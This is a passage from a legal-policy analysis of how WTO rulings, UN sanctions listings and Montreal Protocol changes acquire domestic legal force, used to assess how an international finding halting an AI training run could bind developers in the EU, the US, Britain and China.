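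The judges explained that *Kupferberg* did not help Portugal because the WTO agreements rest on "reciprocal and mutually advantageous arrangements", unlike agreements that create unequal obligations or special ties with the EU. They also cited a recital, an introductory statement of reasons, in the Council's decision approving the WTO agreements. According to that recital, nobody could invoke the agreements directly in European courts.

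Unlike Portugal, the Belgian banana importer Léon Van Parys could cite a WTO ruling in its favour. The WTO had found the EU's banana rules unlawful, and the EU had undertaken to comply. The rules in force in early 1999 still gave importers licences for only about 71% of the Ecuadorian bananas they applied for. In *Léon Van Parys NV v Belgisch Interventie- en Restitutiebureau (BIRB)* (2005), the European Court of Justice held that the company could not rely on WTO law even after a ruling against the EU, because the EU could still negotiate a settlement.

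Companies also sought damages. In one such case, the European Court of Justice (2003) refused to review the EU's ban on hormone-treated meat, partly because a review would have undercut the time allowed for complying with a WTO ruling. The judgment left open whether the court would review the ban once that time had run out.

The answer came in *FIAMM* (2008), which also arose from the banana dispute. With WTO authorisation, the United States had imposed 100% duties on European goods unrelated to bananas. Two Italian exporters sued the EU, as Alemanno (2008) recounts in *European Court rejects damages claim from innocent bystanders*. FIAMM, which made batteries, wanted €10.8 million, and Fedon, which made spectacle cases, wanted €2.3 million. A lower EU court accepted that the EU might owe compensation even for lawful conduct if the damage was "unusual" and "special", but it considered retaliation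 an ordinary risk of exporting.

The Court of Justice rejected the claim more completely. It refused to treat the EU's conduct as unlawful, even though the deadline for complying had passed, and it held that EU law had no general rule of compensation for lawful legislation. The court's press release, *The Community cannot be called upon to make good damage* (2008), mentions a narrow exception, which does not cover lost market share, for legislation that intolerably destroys the substance of property rights or of the freedom to pursue a trade.

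In *FIAMM*, the judges held that a WTO ruling cannot in principle be "fundamentally distinguished" from the rules it applies, so a ruling does not gain direct effect merely because it is final and identifies the violator. This reasoning applies well beyond trade, so a halt finding would have no more force in a European court than the treaty it is based on.

The EU sometimes complies with WTO rulings, but it decides for itself how to do so. In the European Court of Justice's *Rotho Blaas* (2018), an Italian company contested duties on imported screws after the WTO had twice found the underlying measures unlawful. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had repealed the duties two weeks after the second ruling, but only for the future. Under the legislation it used, the Commission "may" repeal or amend a measure after a WTO ruling, which is similar to the American statute on import duties.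 The company could not rely on the rulings to avoid the duties it already owed.

Unlike private companies, the Commission can sue a member state for breaching an agreement that binds the EU. It won such a case against France over the Étang de Berre in the European Court of Justice (*Commission of the European Communities v French Republic*, 2004). Stoyanov (2021), in *Three Decades of the Nakajima Doctrine in EU Law*, describes a 2020 judgment against Hungary confirming that the Commission can do this for WTO law too. These cases often take years. The Court can issue interim orders sooner, but these also bind the state and not the company. In July 2017, for example, the Court ordered Poland to stop logging in the Białowieża Forest about a week after the Commission asked.

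### Would the same reasons apply to a halt?

Suppose the parties to a halt agreement had given up the right to negotiate over compliance, so that no government could offer compensation instead of halting, or ask for a grace period. The Court's argument about room to negotiate would lose most of its force, because the judges based it on the text of the WTO's dispute rules, which leave that room. Governments would no doubt still bargain in private, but a judge who enforced the finding would not be depriving them of anything the treaty allowed.

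The reciprocity argument would be harder to overcome. Each government would agree to halt because the others had agreed too, so the bargain would be at least as reciprocal as a trade deal. After *Medellín*, American courts would probably not enforce a halt finding without a statute, and Chinese courts probably would not either. European developers could then be the only ones a judge could stop against their government's wishes. MIRI's two-country veto would make the imbalance worse, since Washington and Beijing, but not Brussels, could block a finding in advance.

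There is a partial answer to this. In *Kupferberg*, the Court did not insist on identical treatment by foreign courts. In the WTO cases, some of the room for manoeuvre that the Court protected was lawful under the agreements themselves. Under a treaty without exits, the American government could escape its obligations only by breaching the treaty, and it would be odd for European judges to preserve that option for the EU. But they came close to doing so in *FIAMM*, where the EU had already missed its deadline. A strict halt agreement would have a better chance of direct application than WTO law, but I would not expect courts to apply it without some explicit sign that the parties wanted them to.

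### When EU legislation refers to the treaty

The Court recognises two exceptions to its refusal to review EU measures against WTO law, both named after cases from the GATT period. Under *Fediol* (1989), judges will review an EU measure if it refers expressly to specific WTO provisions. Under *Nakajima* (1991), they will do so if the EU intended the measure to implement a particular WTO obligation. In both situations the EU legislature has chosen to limit its own discretion, so judges do not restrict it further by enforcing the international rule.

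Litigants have seldom succeeded by relying on *Nakajima*. Stoyanov points out that a general intention to comply with trade law was originally enough, but *Portugal v Council* later required an intention to implement a particular obligation. He identifies a 1998 rice quota case in which the Court carried out the review, and a 2001 poultry case in which it arguably did so without citing *Nakajima*. The banana company Chiquita's attempt to rely on *Nakajima* failed in 2005, even though the preamble to the EU's revised banana rules stated that the EU should meet its WTO commitments.

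The European Court of Justice tightened the exception again in *European Commission v Rusal Armenal ZAO* (2015). Rusal Armenal, an Armenian maker of aluminium foil, faced a 13.4% duty. The EU had classed Armenia as a non-market economy and used Turkey as the benchmark for normal prices, although Armenia had joined the WTO in 2003. A lower court annulled the duty as it applied to the company, relying on a recital that EU law should adopt the language of the WTO's anti-dumping agreement "as far as possible". The Court of Justice reversed that decision. It held that a general statement in a preamble was not enough, because the intention to implement a particular obligation had to be clear from the contested provision itself. In this case, the EU had devised its own approach to non-market economies.

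Some commentators concluded from the judgment that a preamble can no longer prove the necessary intention. Stoyanov reads the judgment more narrowly, as a decision about one provision with no real counterpart in WTO law. His reading fits the facts, but later claimants have still found the exception very hard to use.

For AI, these exceptions would probably be more useful to developers than to people trying to stop them. Suppose an EU regulation required the Commission to enforce halt findings made under a named article of the treaty. A developer could argue that the Commission's order went further than the article allowed, for example by covering a model too small to fall under it, and the Court could compare the order with the article. If the regulation didn't mention the treaty, the developer would have to rely on EU law alone.

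### The critics and their answer

Much of the criticism concerns the Court's decisions after the EU had lost at the WTO. Antoniadis, in *The Chiquita and Van Parys Judgments*, describes proposals from scholars and from Advocates General, the Court's independent legal advisers, to use *Nakajima* to give effect to WTO rulings against the EU. Piet Eeckhout, whom Stoyanov cites, argued that the "particular obligation" in the Chiquita case was easy to find because the EU had rewritten its banana rules in response to a specific ruling against it.

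Other critics object that FIAMM and Fedon, which had no part in the banana trade, bore the cost of the EU's choice to protect it. *Remedying European Legal Pluralism* concludes that compensation for lawful conduct would have been better, and *The FIAMM judgment or "going bananas" !* calls the case a missed opportunity to spread the cost across society.

The Court's defenders reply that governments designed the WTO system to be flexible. Cepillo Galvín, in *The Case-Law of The Court of Justice of the European Communities*, emphasises that the agreements reserve a role for negotiation, which gives members some autonomy in carrying out their trade policies. The negotiating history supports this view, because WTO members rejected a Swiss proposal to give the rules direct effect. Alemanno acknowledges that a right to damages would have reduced the EU's freedom in trade policy.

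The defenders have the stronger argument on direct effect, because governments had considered it and rejected it. Their case on compensation is weaker, because the EU could have paid two exporters €13.1 million and kept its banana policy.

### Drafting for direct effect

Negotiators can settle most of this themselves. The Court held in *Portugal v Council* that the parties to an agreement are free to decide its effect in their legal systems, and that judges decide only if the agreement does not. Governments now often use that freedom to exclude direct effect. The EU's 2016 trade agreement with Canada, for instance, provides that nobody may invoke it directly in domestic courts. A halt treaty could instead require every party's courts to enforce published findings. Because this requirement would apply equally to the United States and China, it would also weaken the reciprocity objection, provided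 both countries passed any statutes needed to honour it.

As in the United States, the treaty should place the duty on developers and leave nothing for a government to add. It could say, "A developer named in a published halt finding shall suspend the training run within 24 hours." The finding would have to identify the run, and the treaty would have to define suspension. The EU would need to join the treaty in its own right, and the Council would have to avoid attaching a recital like the one it wrote for the WTO.

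Options to pay compensation, delay a halt or renegotiate a finding would make direct effect less likely. So would a clause leaving each state to choose its own means of enforcement, although the Dutch smoking case shows that a treaty with such a clause can still have direct effect. Some governments may refuse to sign without such provisions, in which case negotiators would do better to require an implementing statute from the start. Vague wording would leave a national judge unsure whether the treaty applied directly, and the judge might refer the question to the EU Court of Justice, which took eighteen months to answer in *Rotho Blaas*.

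## How do UN sanctions listings become binding on companies?

UN sanctions listings bind companies through national law, which in some countries follows the UN list automatically and in others changes only when an official acts. The Security Council can order sanctions under Article 41 of the UN Charter, and its committees decide which people and organisations to list. Governments have used this system for decades and have had to repair it several times, so it is probably the best-tested model for a halt finding.

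### One listing, from New York to a bank

On 26 March 2026 a Security Council committee listed Sami Jasim Muhammad Jaata al-Jaburi, a former finance chief of the terrorist group ISIS, making him subject to an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo (UN Security Council, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry*, 2026). The committee has the same fifteen members as the Council and decides by consensus, usually through a written procedure that gives members ten working days to object.

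Hong Kong acted within hours. Its Security Bureau, in *Publication of list of individuals and entities under the United Nations Sanctions* (2026), promised an updated list at about 11 a.m. on 27 March (11 p.m. on the 26th in New York). The Swiss government told companies in *Sanctions* (2026), a notice published on the 27th, that the change took effect "without delay". Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) updated its public list the same day.

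According to the FCDO's *Sanctions Notice* (2026), a British bank that found an account belonging to al-Jaburi then had to freeze the money, avoid dealing with it or making any available to him without a licence or an exception, and report what it had found to the Treasury's sanctions office. Dealing with the money is a crime if the bank knows, or has reasonable cause to suspect, who it belongs to. Since 2022 the Treasury has also been able to fine a firm without proving that it knew.

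The EU took six days. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/819* (2026) added al-Jaburi to the EU's own list on 1 April, the 355th amendment to a regulation from 2002, and took effect on publication. Anyone holding his money in the EU had therefore had nearly a week's public warning, unless national law filled the gap. (The Danish business authority has its own freeze entry for him, Erhvervsstyrelsen's *FN-sanktioner mod ISIL og Al-Qaida d. 26. marts 2026* (2026), which gives the date of the UN's update.)

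Removals can also take effect at different times in different places. Britain lifted its freeze on the Syrian group Al-Nusrah Front on 2 March 2026 after a UN decision, as FCDO announced, but the European Commission (2026) did not publish the EU's removal until 10 March. Banks in Paris therefore had to keep the group's money frozen for about a week after banks in London could release it.

The UN decision on al-Jaburi changed very little in the United States. The Treasury had sanctioned him more than ten years earlier, in September 2015, and Iraq had held him in custody since October 2021, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Sami Jasim*.

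### Five systems and three routes

Britain and Switzerland incorporate UN listings automatically, the EU and China impose a duty to act, and the United States gives the President a discretionary power. None of these five systems relies on courts to apply a listing directly.

In Britain, when ministers make regulations to carry out UN sanctions, section 13 of the *Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018* requires them to cover everyone the UN has named. It also lets the regulations refer to a UN resolution "as varied or supplemented from time to time". Ministers used this permission in *The ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida (United Nations Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*, where regulation 5 applies the freeze to each person "for the time being named" on the UN list. The FCDO's notice therefore only publicises a duty that already exists. The notice dates al-Jaburi's designation to 27 March,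 but the regulations had covered him since the committee's decision the day before.

Switzerland adopted a similar rule in 2016. Until then, its government had to amend the relevant sanctions regulation whenever the UN changed a list. The new rule took effect on 4 March and covers only lists of names, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, must still adopt any change in the sanctions themselves, such as a new trade ban.

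In the EU, member states first agree unanimously on a foreign-policy decision. The Council, where their ministers meet, then adopts a regulation under Article 215 TFEU. The regulation binds companies throughout the EU without national legislation. Once a regulation exists for a UN list, adding names is routine. Under the al-Qaida regulation, the Commission "shall" add a newly listed person as soon as the UN committee has supplied its reasons. The amendment still has to be written and published, which accounts for the delay in al-Jaburi's case.

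China long relied on notices in which the Foreign Ministry, authorised by the cabinet, sent UN resolutions to other agencies, as the Open Nuclear Network's *Overview of the DPRK Sanctions Regime* describes for North Korea. The Global Law Office (2023), a Chinese law firm, wrote that such notices "lack a clear legal force". Article 35 of the Foreign Relations Law, passed in June 2023, supplied a legal basis by providing that the state "shall" take measures to implement binding sanctions resolutions, as Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* explains. This is a duty to act, but a Chinese court is unlikely to order the Foreign Ministry to issue the required notice if the ministry has decided to withhold it.

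The American law is older and leaves more to the government's discretion. Under section 5 of the UN Participation Act of 1945, reproduced in GovInfo's *Economic and communication sanctions pursuant to United Nations Security Council Resolution*, the President "may" act when the Council calls on the United States to apply measures under Article 41. The President can then regulate or prohibit economic relations and communications with the foreign country or people concerned. This is usually done by executive order, after which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control issues detailed rules and publishes the names of those sanctioned. Wilful violations are punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to twenty years in prison.

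Presidents have sometimes used section 5 quickly. The Security Council imposed an arms embargo on Rwanda on 17 May 1994, during the genocide, and President Bill Clinton's order took effect nine days later. Presidents more often combine section 5 with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which requires no UN decision, so the Treasury could sanction al-Jaburi a decade before the UN did.

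### "Without delay"

The pressure on countries to act quickly comes mainly from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its Recommendations 6 and 7 call on countries to freeze the assets of people on certain UN lists "without delay", which its glossary defines as ideally within hours of the UN's decision. Although the recommendations are not a treaty, FATF evaluates countries against them and publicly names those with serious weaknesses. Banks then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion.

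Hong Kong, Britain and Switzerland met that standard for the al-Jaburi listing, but the EU did not. FATF evaluators have criticised the EU's delays for years, and several member states have passed national measures that apply in the meantime.

FATF also grades how well each country's system works in practice, from low to high. For UN freezes aimed at the spread of weapons of mass destruction, it rated the United States "high" and Switzerland "substantial" in 2016, Britain "high" in 2018, and China "low" in 2019, four years before Article 35 existed. The American grade suggests that good compliance does not require automatic incorporation, since the President has no statutory duty to act. A large sanctions office, heavy fines and a government that wants the sanctions enforced seem to matter at least as much as the wording of the statute. Britain's present regulations cannot explain its grade,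 because they came later.

### Iran, September 2025

The return of UN sanctions on Iran tested how governments act when they disagree about whether a UN decision is valid. Security Council Resolution 2231 had lifted the sanctions as part of the 2015 nuclear deal. Under the resolution's "snapback" procedure, the sanctions would return thirty days after a participant complained of serious non-performance, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that vote.

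France, Germany and Britain made the complaint on 28 August 2025 (bne IntelliNews, *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*, 2025). China and Russia proposed a six-month delay, but their draft failed (Yeni Şafak, *EU reimposes sanctions on Iran over nuclear activities*, 2025). The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September (Mayer Brown, *EU Reintroduces Sanctions Against Iran Following UN Snapback*, 2025).

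The EU took less than two days to reimpose its sanctions on Iran. Steptoe's *The EU Reimposes Nuclear-Related Sanctions on Iran* lists six legal instruments, four of which entered into force on 29 September. They restored the UN freezes, which cover Bank Sepah, a major Iranian bank, and the EU's own wider sanctions. Trade restrictions followed on 30 September, according to Baker McKenzie's *Sanctions on Iran Reinstated Following Triggering of JCPOA Snapback by E3*. The EU rebuilt an entire sanctions programme in a third of the time it later took to add al-Jaburi, but it had a month's notice, old texts to work from and two member states that had started the process. The United States had kept its own sanctions on Iran since 2018 and had little to change.

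China and Russia called the snapback legally void, and in October they and Iran told the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired. Neither China nor Russia has publicly announced domestic rules to restore the sanctions. China could argue that Article 35 did not require such rules, because the article covers only binding resolutions and China does not consider the snapback binding. A Chinese company that resumed business with Bank Sepah would therefore probably break no Chinese law, even if most of the Security Council objected.

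Five years earlier, in September 2020, the United States announced that it had triggered snapback itself, although it had left the nuclear deal in 2018. Almost every other Council member rejected the claim, and Britain and the EU did not change their laws.

A halt finding could easily cause the same kind of dispute, especially if a majority of states could outvote the country where the developer trains its models. A statute that automatically gives effect to the international body's findings would also have to settle who decides whether a contested finding is valid. It could, for example, make publication in the body's official register conclusive proof of validity.

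### Rhodesian chrome and a later statute

Congress can also withdraw the domestic force it has given to UN sanctions. In 1966 the Security Council, with American support, ordered an embargo on Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, where a white minority had seized power. President Lyndon Johnson used section 5 to make violations a crime. In 1971 Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which barred the President from banning imports of a strategic material from a non-communist country while the United States allowed imports of it from communist ones. This covered Rhodesian chromite, the ore used to make chromium for steel, because the United States also imported chromite from the Soviet Union, which supplied 60% of American imports of the metallurgical grade in 1970.

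The Treasury licensed imports, and companies including Union Carbide began buying Rhodesian ore. Congressman Charles Diggs and others sued to stop the imports. In *Diggs v. Shultz*, McGowan (1972) wrote for a federal appeals court that some of the plaintiffs had the right to sue, because the embargo was meant to help people like them. They still lost, because although the judge accepted that Congress had acted "in blatant disregard of our treaty undertakings", he held that it had the constitutional power to do so and that the courts could not stop it.

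The plaintiffs had suggested that the President could obey both the statute and the UN by banning Soviet chromite as well, or by taking chromite off the list of strategic materials. The court refused to impose either measure because both involved defence and foreign policy.

American firms could lawfully import Rhodesian chrome until Congress amended section 5 in March 1977 to restore the embargo, according to the federal audit office, GAO. The amendment let the President exempt chromium already on its way to the United States. It also barred customs from releasing certain steel products without a certificate of origin from the producing country's government, because nobody can tell from a steel bar where its chromium came from. An AI statute would face similar questions about training runs already under way and about computation that inspectors cannot identify by looking at a data centre.

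Under *Diggs*, even a very strong implementing statute would bind American developers only until Congress overrode it. Supporters of a halt cannot write a statute that prevents this, but they could make a reversal more visible by requiring Congress to name the halt statute when overriding it.

### Ahmed and the missing authority of Parliament

The British failure came from giving Parliament too small a role at the start. Before 2018, Britain carried out many UN sanctions under the United Nations Act 1946, which let ministers make any order "necessary or expedient" to give effect to a Security Council decision. In 2006 the Treasury used the Act for two asset-freezing orders. One let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. The other automatically froze the assets of anyone on the UN's al-Qaida and Taliban list, much as the present regulations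 do.

In *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others (FC)* (2010), the UK Supreme Court struck down the first order unanimously and the automatic freeze in the second by six votes to one. Lord Hope's leading judgment relied on the principle of legality, under which judges do not read general words in a statute as permission to override fundamental rights. The first order, on terrorism, exceeded the Treasury's power because it applied a test of reasonable suspicion, which the UN resolutions did not require. The automatic freeze went no further than the UN required, but it gave listed people no way to challenge their listing before an independent judge.

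An undisclosed country had put Hani Youssef, one of the men in the case, on the UN list. The British government's own order kept his assets frozen even while the government was trying to have him removed from the list.

Lord Brown, dissenting on the second order, thought the lack of a hearing followed unavoidably from the Security Council's demands, so an Act of Parliament would have had the same defect. This is a fair point, but it doesn't quite answer the majority's concern about who had authorised the interference with people's rights. Australia and New Zealand had left that decision to their parliaments. MPs voting on a bill would have had to face the lack of a hearing, whereas the 1946 Act let ministers make the orders with almost no parliamentary scrutiny.

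The Treasury asked the UK Supreme Court to suspend its ruling for some weeks while the government arranged new legislation. The court refused, saying it would not take part in a procedure "designed to obfuscate the effect of its judgment". Parliament passed a temporary Act within two weeks of the first judgment. People on the al-Qaida list remained subject to an EU freeze that then applied in Britain.

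The 2018 Act gave the automatic link to UN lists the express parliamentary approval it had lacked. A listed person can now also ask the government to seek their removal, and can go to court if it refuses. Under EU law, al-Jaburi can ask the Commission for the grounds for his listing, submit observations and challenge the regulation in court, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Notice for the attention of Sami Jasim Muhammad Jaata Al-Jaburi* (2026). The EU has offered this kind of review since its highest court ruled in *Kadi* that a UN listing does not justify freezing a person's assets without giving them a way to contest it.

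A minister who used a broadly worded emergency power to halt a billion-dollar training run would face the legal objection raised in *Ahmed*. A company's interest in finishing a training run is weaker than a person's interest in being able to buy food, but it is still a property interest, and a developer would have better lawyers than most people on a terrorism list.

### From a name to a training run

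Automatic incorporation works for sanctions because a listing leaves a bank little to interpret. Al-Jaburi's entry includes his aliases, nationality, identity-card numbers and mother's name, and the bank's software compares them with its customer records. Some ambiguity remains, since the British notice gives two dates of birth and two countries of birth, and grades some aliases as "low quality". A training run has no comparable identifiers, so a halt finding would have to specify the developer, the data centres, the starting date and perhaps the serial numbers of the chips.

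A finding that described the run too narrowly would be easy to evade. The developer could stop the named run, load the latest saved copy of the model and continue under another name. To deter similar evasion, British sanctions law extends a freeze to companies that a listed person owns or controls, and makes deliberately circumventing it a separate offence. A halt statute could likewise treat any further training of the saved model as the same run, wherever in the corporate group it took place.

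A finding might instead cover a class of runs, such as those producing models with a certain dangerous capability. Automatic incorporation would work badly here, because a developer might not know whether its model belonged to the class until someone had tested it. A national regulator would have to make that technical judgement and name the developers concerned, so the finding would no longer bind them automatically, and the regulator's duty to act would add delay. For a finding that names a single run, the British model seems better, provided that criminal liability begins only when the developer has notice. The British rule on knowledge already limits banks' criminal liability in this way, although the Treasury can fine them regardless of what they knew.

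Sanctions also have an enforcement advantage over a halt order, because much of the work falls on banks, which are usually indifferent to the person whose account they freeze. The developer itself would have to carry out a halt order, and it may have spent $600 million on the run. A statute could also place duties on companies with less at stake, by forbidding cloud companies and data-centre operators to supply computing power to a run once they knew of the finding. This would help only in some cases, because many large developers own or control much of their hardware.

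Adding the developer to an ordinary sanctions list would be a poor way to enforce a halt. It would block rent, electricity payments and salaries, including those of the staff needed to secure the model, unless officials issued licences for them. If the Security Council made a halt finding under Article 41, section 5 of the UN Participation Act would let the President restrict the developer's foreign dealings, but it is doubtful that this power would reach an American company training on its own chips in Texas. Government lawyers would rely on the section's reference to economic relations "involving any property" under American jurisdiction, but Congress wrote that phrase for embargoes. Section 5 would not apply at all to a finding by any other international body.

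Under sanctions law, governments freeze assets first and owners can contest the freeze afterwards, because money can leave an account in seconds. The same order makes sense for a halt. The developer can save the partly trained model and resume training if it wins its challenge. Idle chips are expensive, but governments seldom pay for losses caused by a sanctions freeze either. Securing the saved model would be more urgent than stopping the computation, because an employee could copy the model abroad within hours of the announcement, whereas the computation, at 60% complete, still has two months to go.

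## How did ozone law turn treaty changes into limits on companies?

In the United States, the Clean Air Act, as amended in 1990, turned changes to the ozone treaty into limits on companies. The Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to keep up with the treaty, but this requirement takes effect more slowly than a UN sanctions listing. This is because the treaty limits each country's total output of a chemical, and no producer knows its share until an agency has divided up the total.

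### Adjustments, amendments and decisions

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required only a 50% cut by 1998 in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and aerosols. Its parties have since changed its requirements through adjustments, amendments and ordinary decisions, which differ considerably in legal force.

An adjustment changes the timetable for a chemical that the treaty already controls. Under Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the treaty's secretariat must send the proposal to the parties at least six months before the meeting where they will consider it. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote can adopt the adjustment if it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment is then "binding on all Parties", including those that voted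 against it, and countries do not have to ratify it. It takes effect six months after the UN sends formal notice, unless the parties choose another date.

An amendment changes the treaty itself, for instance by adding a chemical, and binds only the countries that ratify it. In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties agreed to both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments, which brought forward the end of CFCs, bound every party from 22 September 1993, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). The amendment, which added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a less damaging substitute for CFCs, needed twenty ratifications to take effect.

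The parties also take ordinary decisions at their meetings, for example on exemptions. The Ozone Secretariat called these "an important supplementary body of law", but the Protocol has no general clause that makes them binding, as Article 2(9) does for adjustments.

### How the Clean Air Act follows the treaty

Congress put the basic prohibition in the statute. Section 604, in the U.S. Code, makes it "unlawful for any person to produce" CFCs above a falling percentage of that person's own output in 1986, and bans production completely from 2000. This addresses companies directly, as the treaty does not. Other sections then connect the prohibition to the treaty:

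- Section 601 defines the Protocol as "including adjustments adopted by Parties thereto and amendments that have entered into force" (U.S. Code (2015)), so the statute's references to the treaty keep up with later changes.
- Section 606 provides that EPA "shall promulgate regulations" with a faster schedule if "the Montreal Protocol is modified" to cut a chemical sooner than the Act does (U.S. Code). EPA must also speed up if it finds that the science may require it or that substitutes make it practicable.
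- Section 614 provides that if the Act and the Protocol conflict, "the more stringent provision shall govern" (U.S. Code).

Section 606 requires EPA to act but sets no deadline for a rule triggered by a treaty change. EPA must first publish a proposal and take public comments. Anyone may petition for faster cuts. EPA then has 180 days to answer and, if it agrees, a year to issue the final rule. Elsewhere, the Act lets people sue over unreasonable delay, but only after giving EPA 180 days' notice.

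EPA has treated section 614 as an instruction to the agency to set schedules at least as strict as the parties have agreed. A new international limit would be hard to apply to companies automatically, even if the Protocol includes its adjustments and the stricter provision governs. The treaty's limits read "Each Party shall ensure" that national production stays below some percentage, and they don't specify how much an individual factory may make.

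### From Copenhagen to the end of CFC production

On 11 February 1992, nine months before the Copenhagen meeting, President George H. W. Bush committed the United States to a faster phaseout. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on the Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (Fitzwater, 1992) announced that nearly all American production of these substances would stop by the end of 1995, and noted that the 1990 law already gave the White House the authority to do this. American output of CFCs was by then 42% below its 1986 level.

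On 25 November 1992 the parties agreed to the same end date (EPA's *Accelerated Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1992)) and to hold production in 1994 and 1995 to 25% of the 1986 level. EPA proposed a rule on 18 March 1993, announced the final version on 30 November and published it on 10 December as *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993). The rule took effect on 1 January 1994 and changed a CFC producer's limits as follows.

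| Year | Limit in the 1990 Act (% of 1986 output) | Limit under the 1993 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 65 | 25 |
| 1995 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 40 | 0 |
| 1997 to 1999 | 15 each year | 0 |
| 2000 onwards | 0 | 0 |

Under the original schedule, a company that made 1,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could have made another 2,000 tonnes from 1994 onwards, but the new rule let it make only 500. Most American production had ended by 1996, apart from production for exempted uses such as asthma inhalers and some for developing countries. Owners of old equipment could keep using recycled or stockpiled CFCs, as EPA (1993) emphasised when announcing the rule.

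EPA could set stricter limits than the treaty required, but not looser ones. An industry group, the Alliance for a Responsible CFC Policy, had asked for 40% in 1994 and for limited production until 2000 to service existing refrigerators and air conditioners. More than 100 million American vehicle air conditioners still used one type of CFC, and EPA expected recycling to fall short of demand. EPA wrote that it could not allow more than 25% in 1995 "because the Protocol establishes the level". For methyl chloroform, a solvent, it set a 1995 limit of 30%, although the parties had allowed 50%.

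This was an easy test of the legal process. The President wanted the faster phaseout, and EPA relied on its own scientific findings as well as the treaty. DuPont, which had historically held about half of all production allowances, announced that it would stop making CFCs a year before the deadline, and EPA worried more about shortages than defiance. EPA estimated that the faster phaseout of CFCs and similar chemicals would cost $7 billion and bring benefits of at least $48 billion. A developer in the middle of a training run would have much more to lose from complying, and perhaps no substitute to sell.

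### Methyl bromide goes to court

Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests, was more difficult politically. EPA's 1993 rule would have ended its production in 2001, while the treaty at that time only froze production. In 1997 the parties adjusted the Protocol to end production in developed countries by 2005. Congress then postponed the American deadline to match, and in October 1998 it told EPA to follow the treaty's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998". For this one chemical, the fixed date meant that the law no longer automatically followed changes to the treaty.

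The Protocol lets the parties exempt "critical uses" of methyl bromide from the ban, in amounts they agree on. For 2005, the United States asked for about 10,000 metric tons. The parties deadlocked in November 2003, called an extraordinary meeting, and in March 2004 approved 8,942 tons. Of this, 7,659 tons could be new production and the rest had to come from stocks. The parties also decided that countries should allow new production only if existing stocks were insufficient and they had taken every feasible step to reduce the need for it.

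EPA authorized the full amounts in December 2004. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, objected in court that EPA had not reduced new production to reflect the American stockpile, which seems to have been at least as large as the whole exemption. It also objected that EPA had let non-critical users draw on the stockpile and had not reconsidered whether farmers needed so much. NRDC argued that the parties' decisions limit EPA's statutory power, because the Clean Air Act allows critical-use exemptions only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol" and the Protocol leaves the terms of those exemptions to the parties. EPA replied that it had kept to the agreed tonnages and that the rest of the decisions was "hortatory", meaning encouraged but not required.

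NRDC first had to show that the rule harmed its members. The court initially dismissed the case because NRDC had not shown this, but reversed itself on rehearing. The rule gave each person a lifetime risk of about one in 129,000 of developing a nonfatal skin cancer, by EPA's own figures. The judges inferred that two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would get cancer because of the rule, and held that this was enough harm for NRDC to sue. A group suing to enforce a halt finding would need a comparable estimate for a training run. Both sides accepted the risk model in NRDC's case, but it is hard to see which model both sides would accept for a training run.

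NRDC then lost on the merits. In the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), Judge Raymond Randolph held that the parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts cannot enforce them. He called the critical-use clause an "agreement to agree". In his view, the decisions filled a gap in the treaty rather than interpreting it, because the treaty set no conditions on the exemption. If the United States signed a fuel-saving treaty with France and Germany and the parties later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, he wrote, nobody would think that American law had changed.

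Two constitutional doubts lay behind this reading. If the decisions were law, Congress would have either given lawmaking power to an international body, which raises a question under the nondelegation doctrine, or let that body amend a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. Randolph did not rule on either point. Judges prefer to read statutes in ways that avoid serious constitutional questions, and he found it "far more plausible" that Congress and the treaty had created a continuing political commitment. He added that side agreements made after ratification are not the law of the land "without congressional action".

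Both sides agreed that the methyl bromide decisions were not adjustments, and the court noted that Congress had expressly included adjustments in its definition of the Protocol. The ruling therefore left in place EPA's duty to follow a tighter schedule adopted through an adjustment.

### How far does the ruling reach?

Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but called the holding "precise and limited". In his view, it rested on the fact that nothing in the Protocol suggested these decisions bound domestic courts, and that the decisions did not clarify any ambiguous term. He contrasted them with a 1966 agreement among airlines, which a court had used to decide what "embarking" meant in an older treaty on air travel. He also left open whether American courts must follow the ruling of a tribunal whose authority the United States has accepted, a question the Supreme Court largely answered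 two years later in *Medellín*.

On Edwards's reading, a halt finding might have some effect in court if the international body was interpreting a term in the treaty. For example, if the treaty and its implementing statute prohibited training a model with "dangerous capabilities", and the body found that a certain model had them, a judge could treat the finding as evidence of what the words meant. If the treaty only let the body order pauses when it saw fit, the finding would look much more like the methyl bromide decisions.

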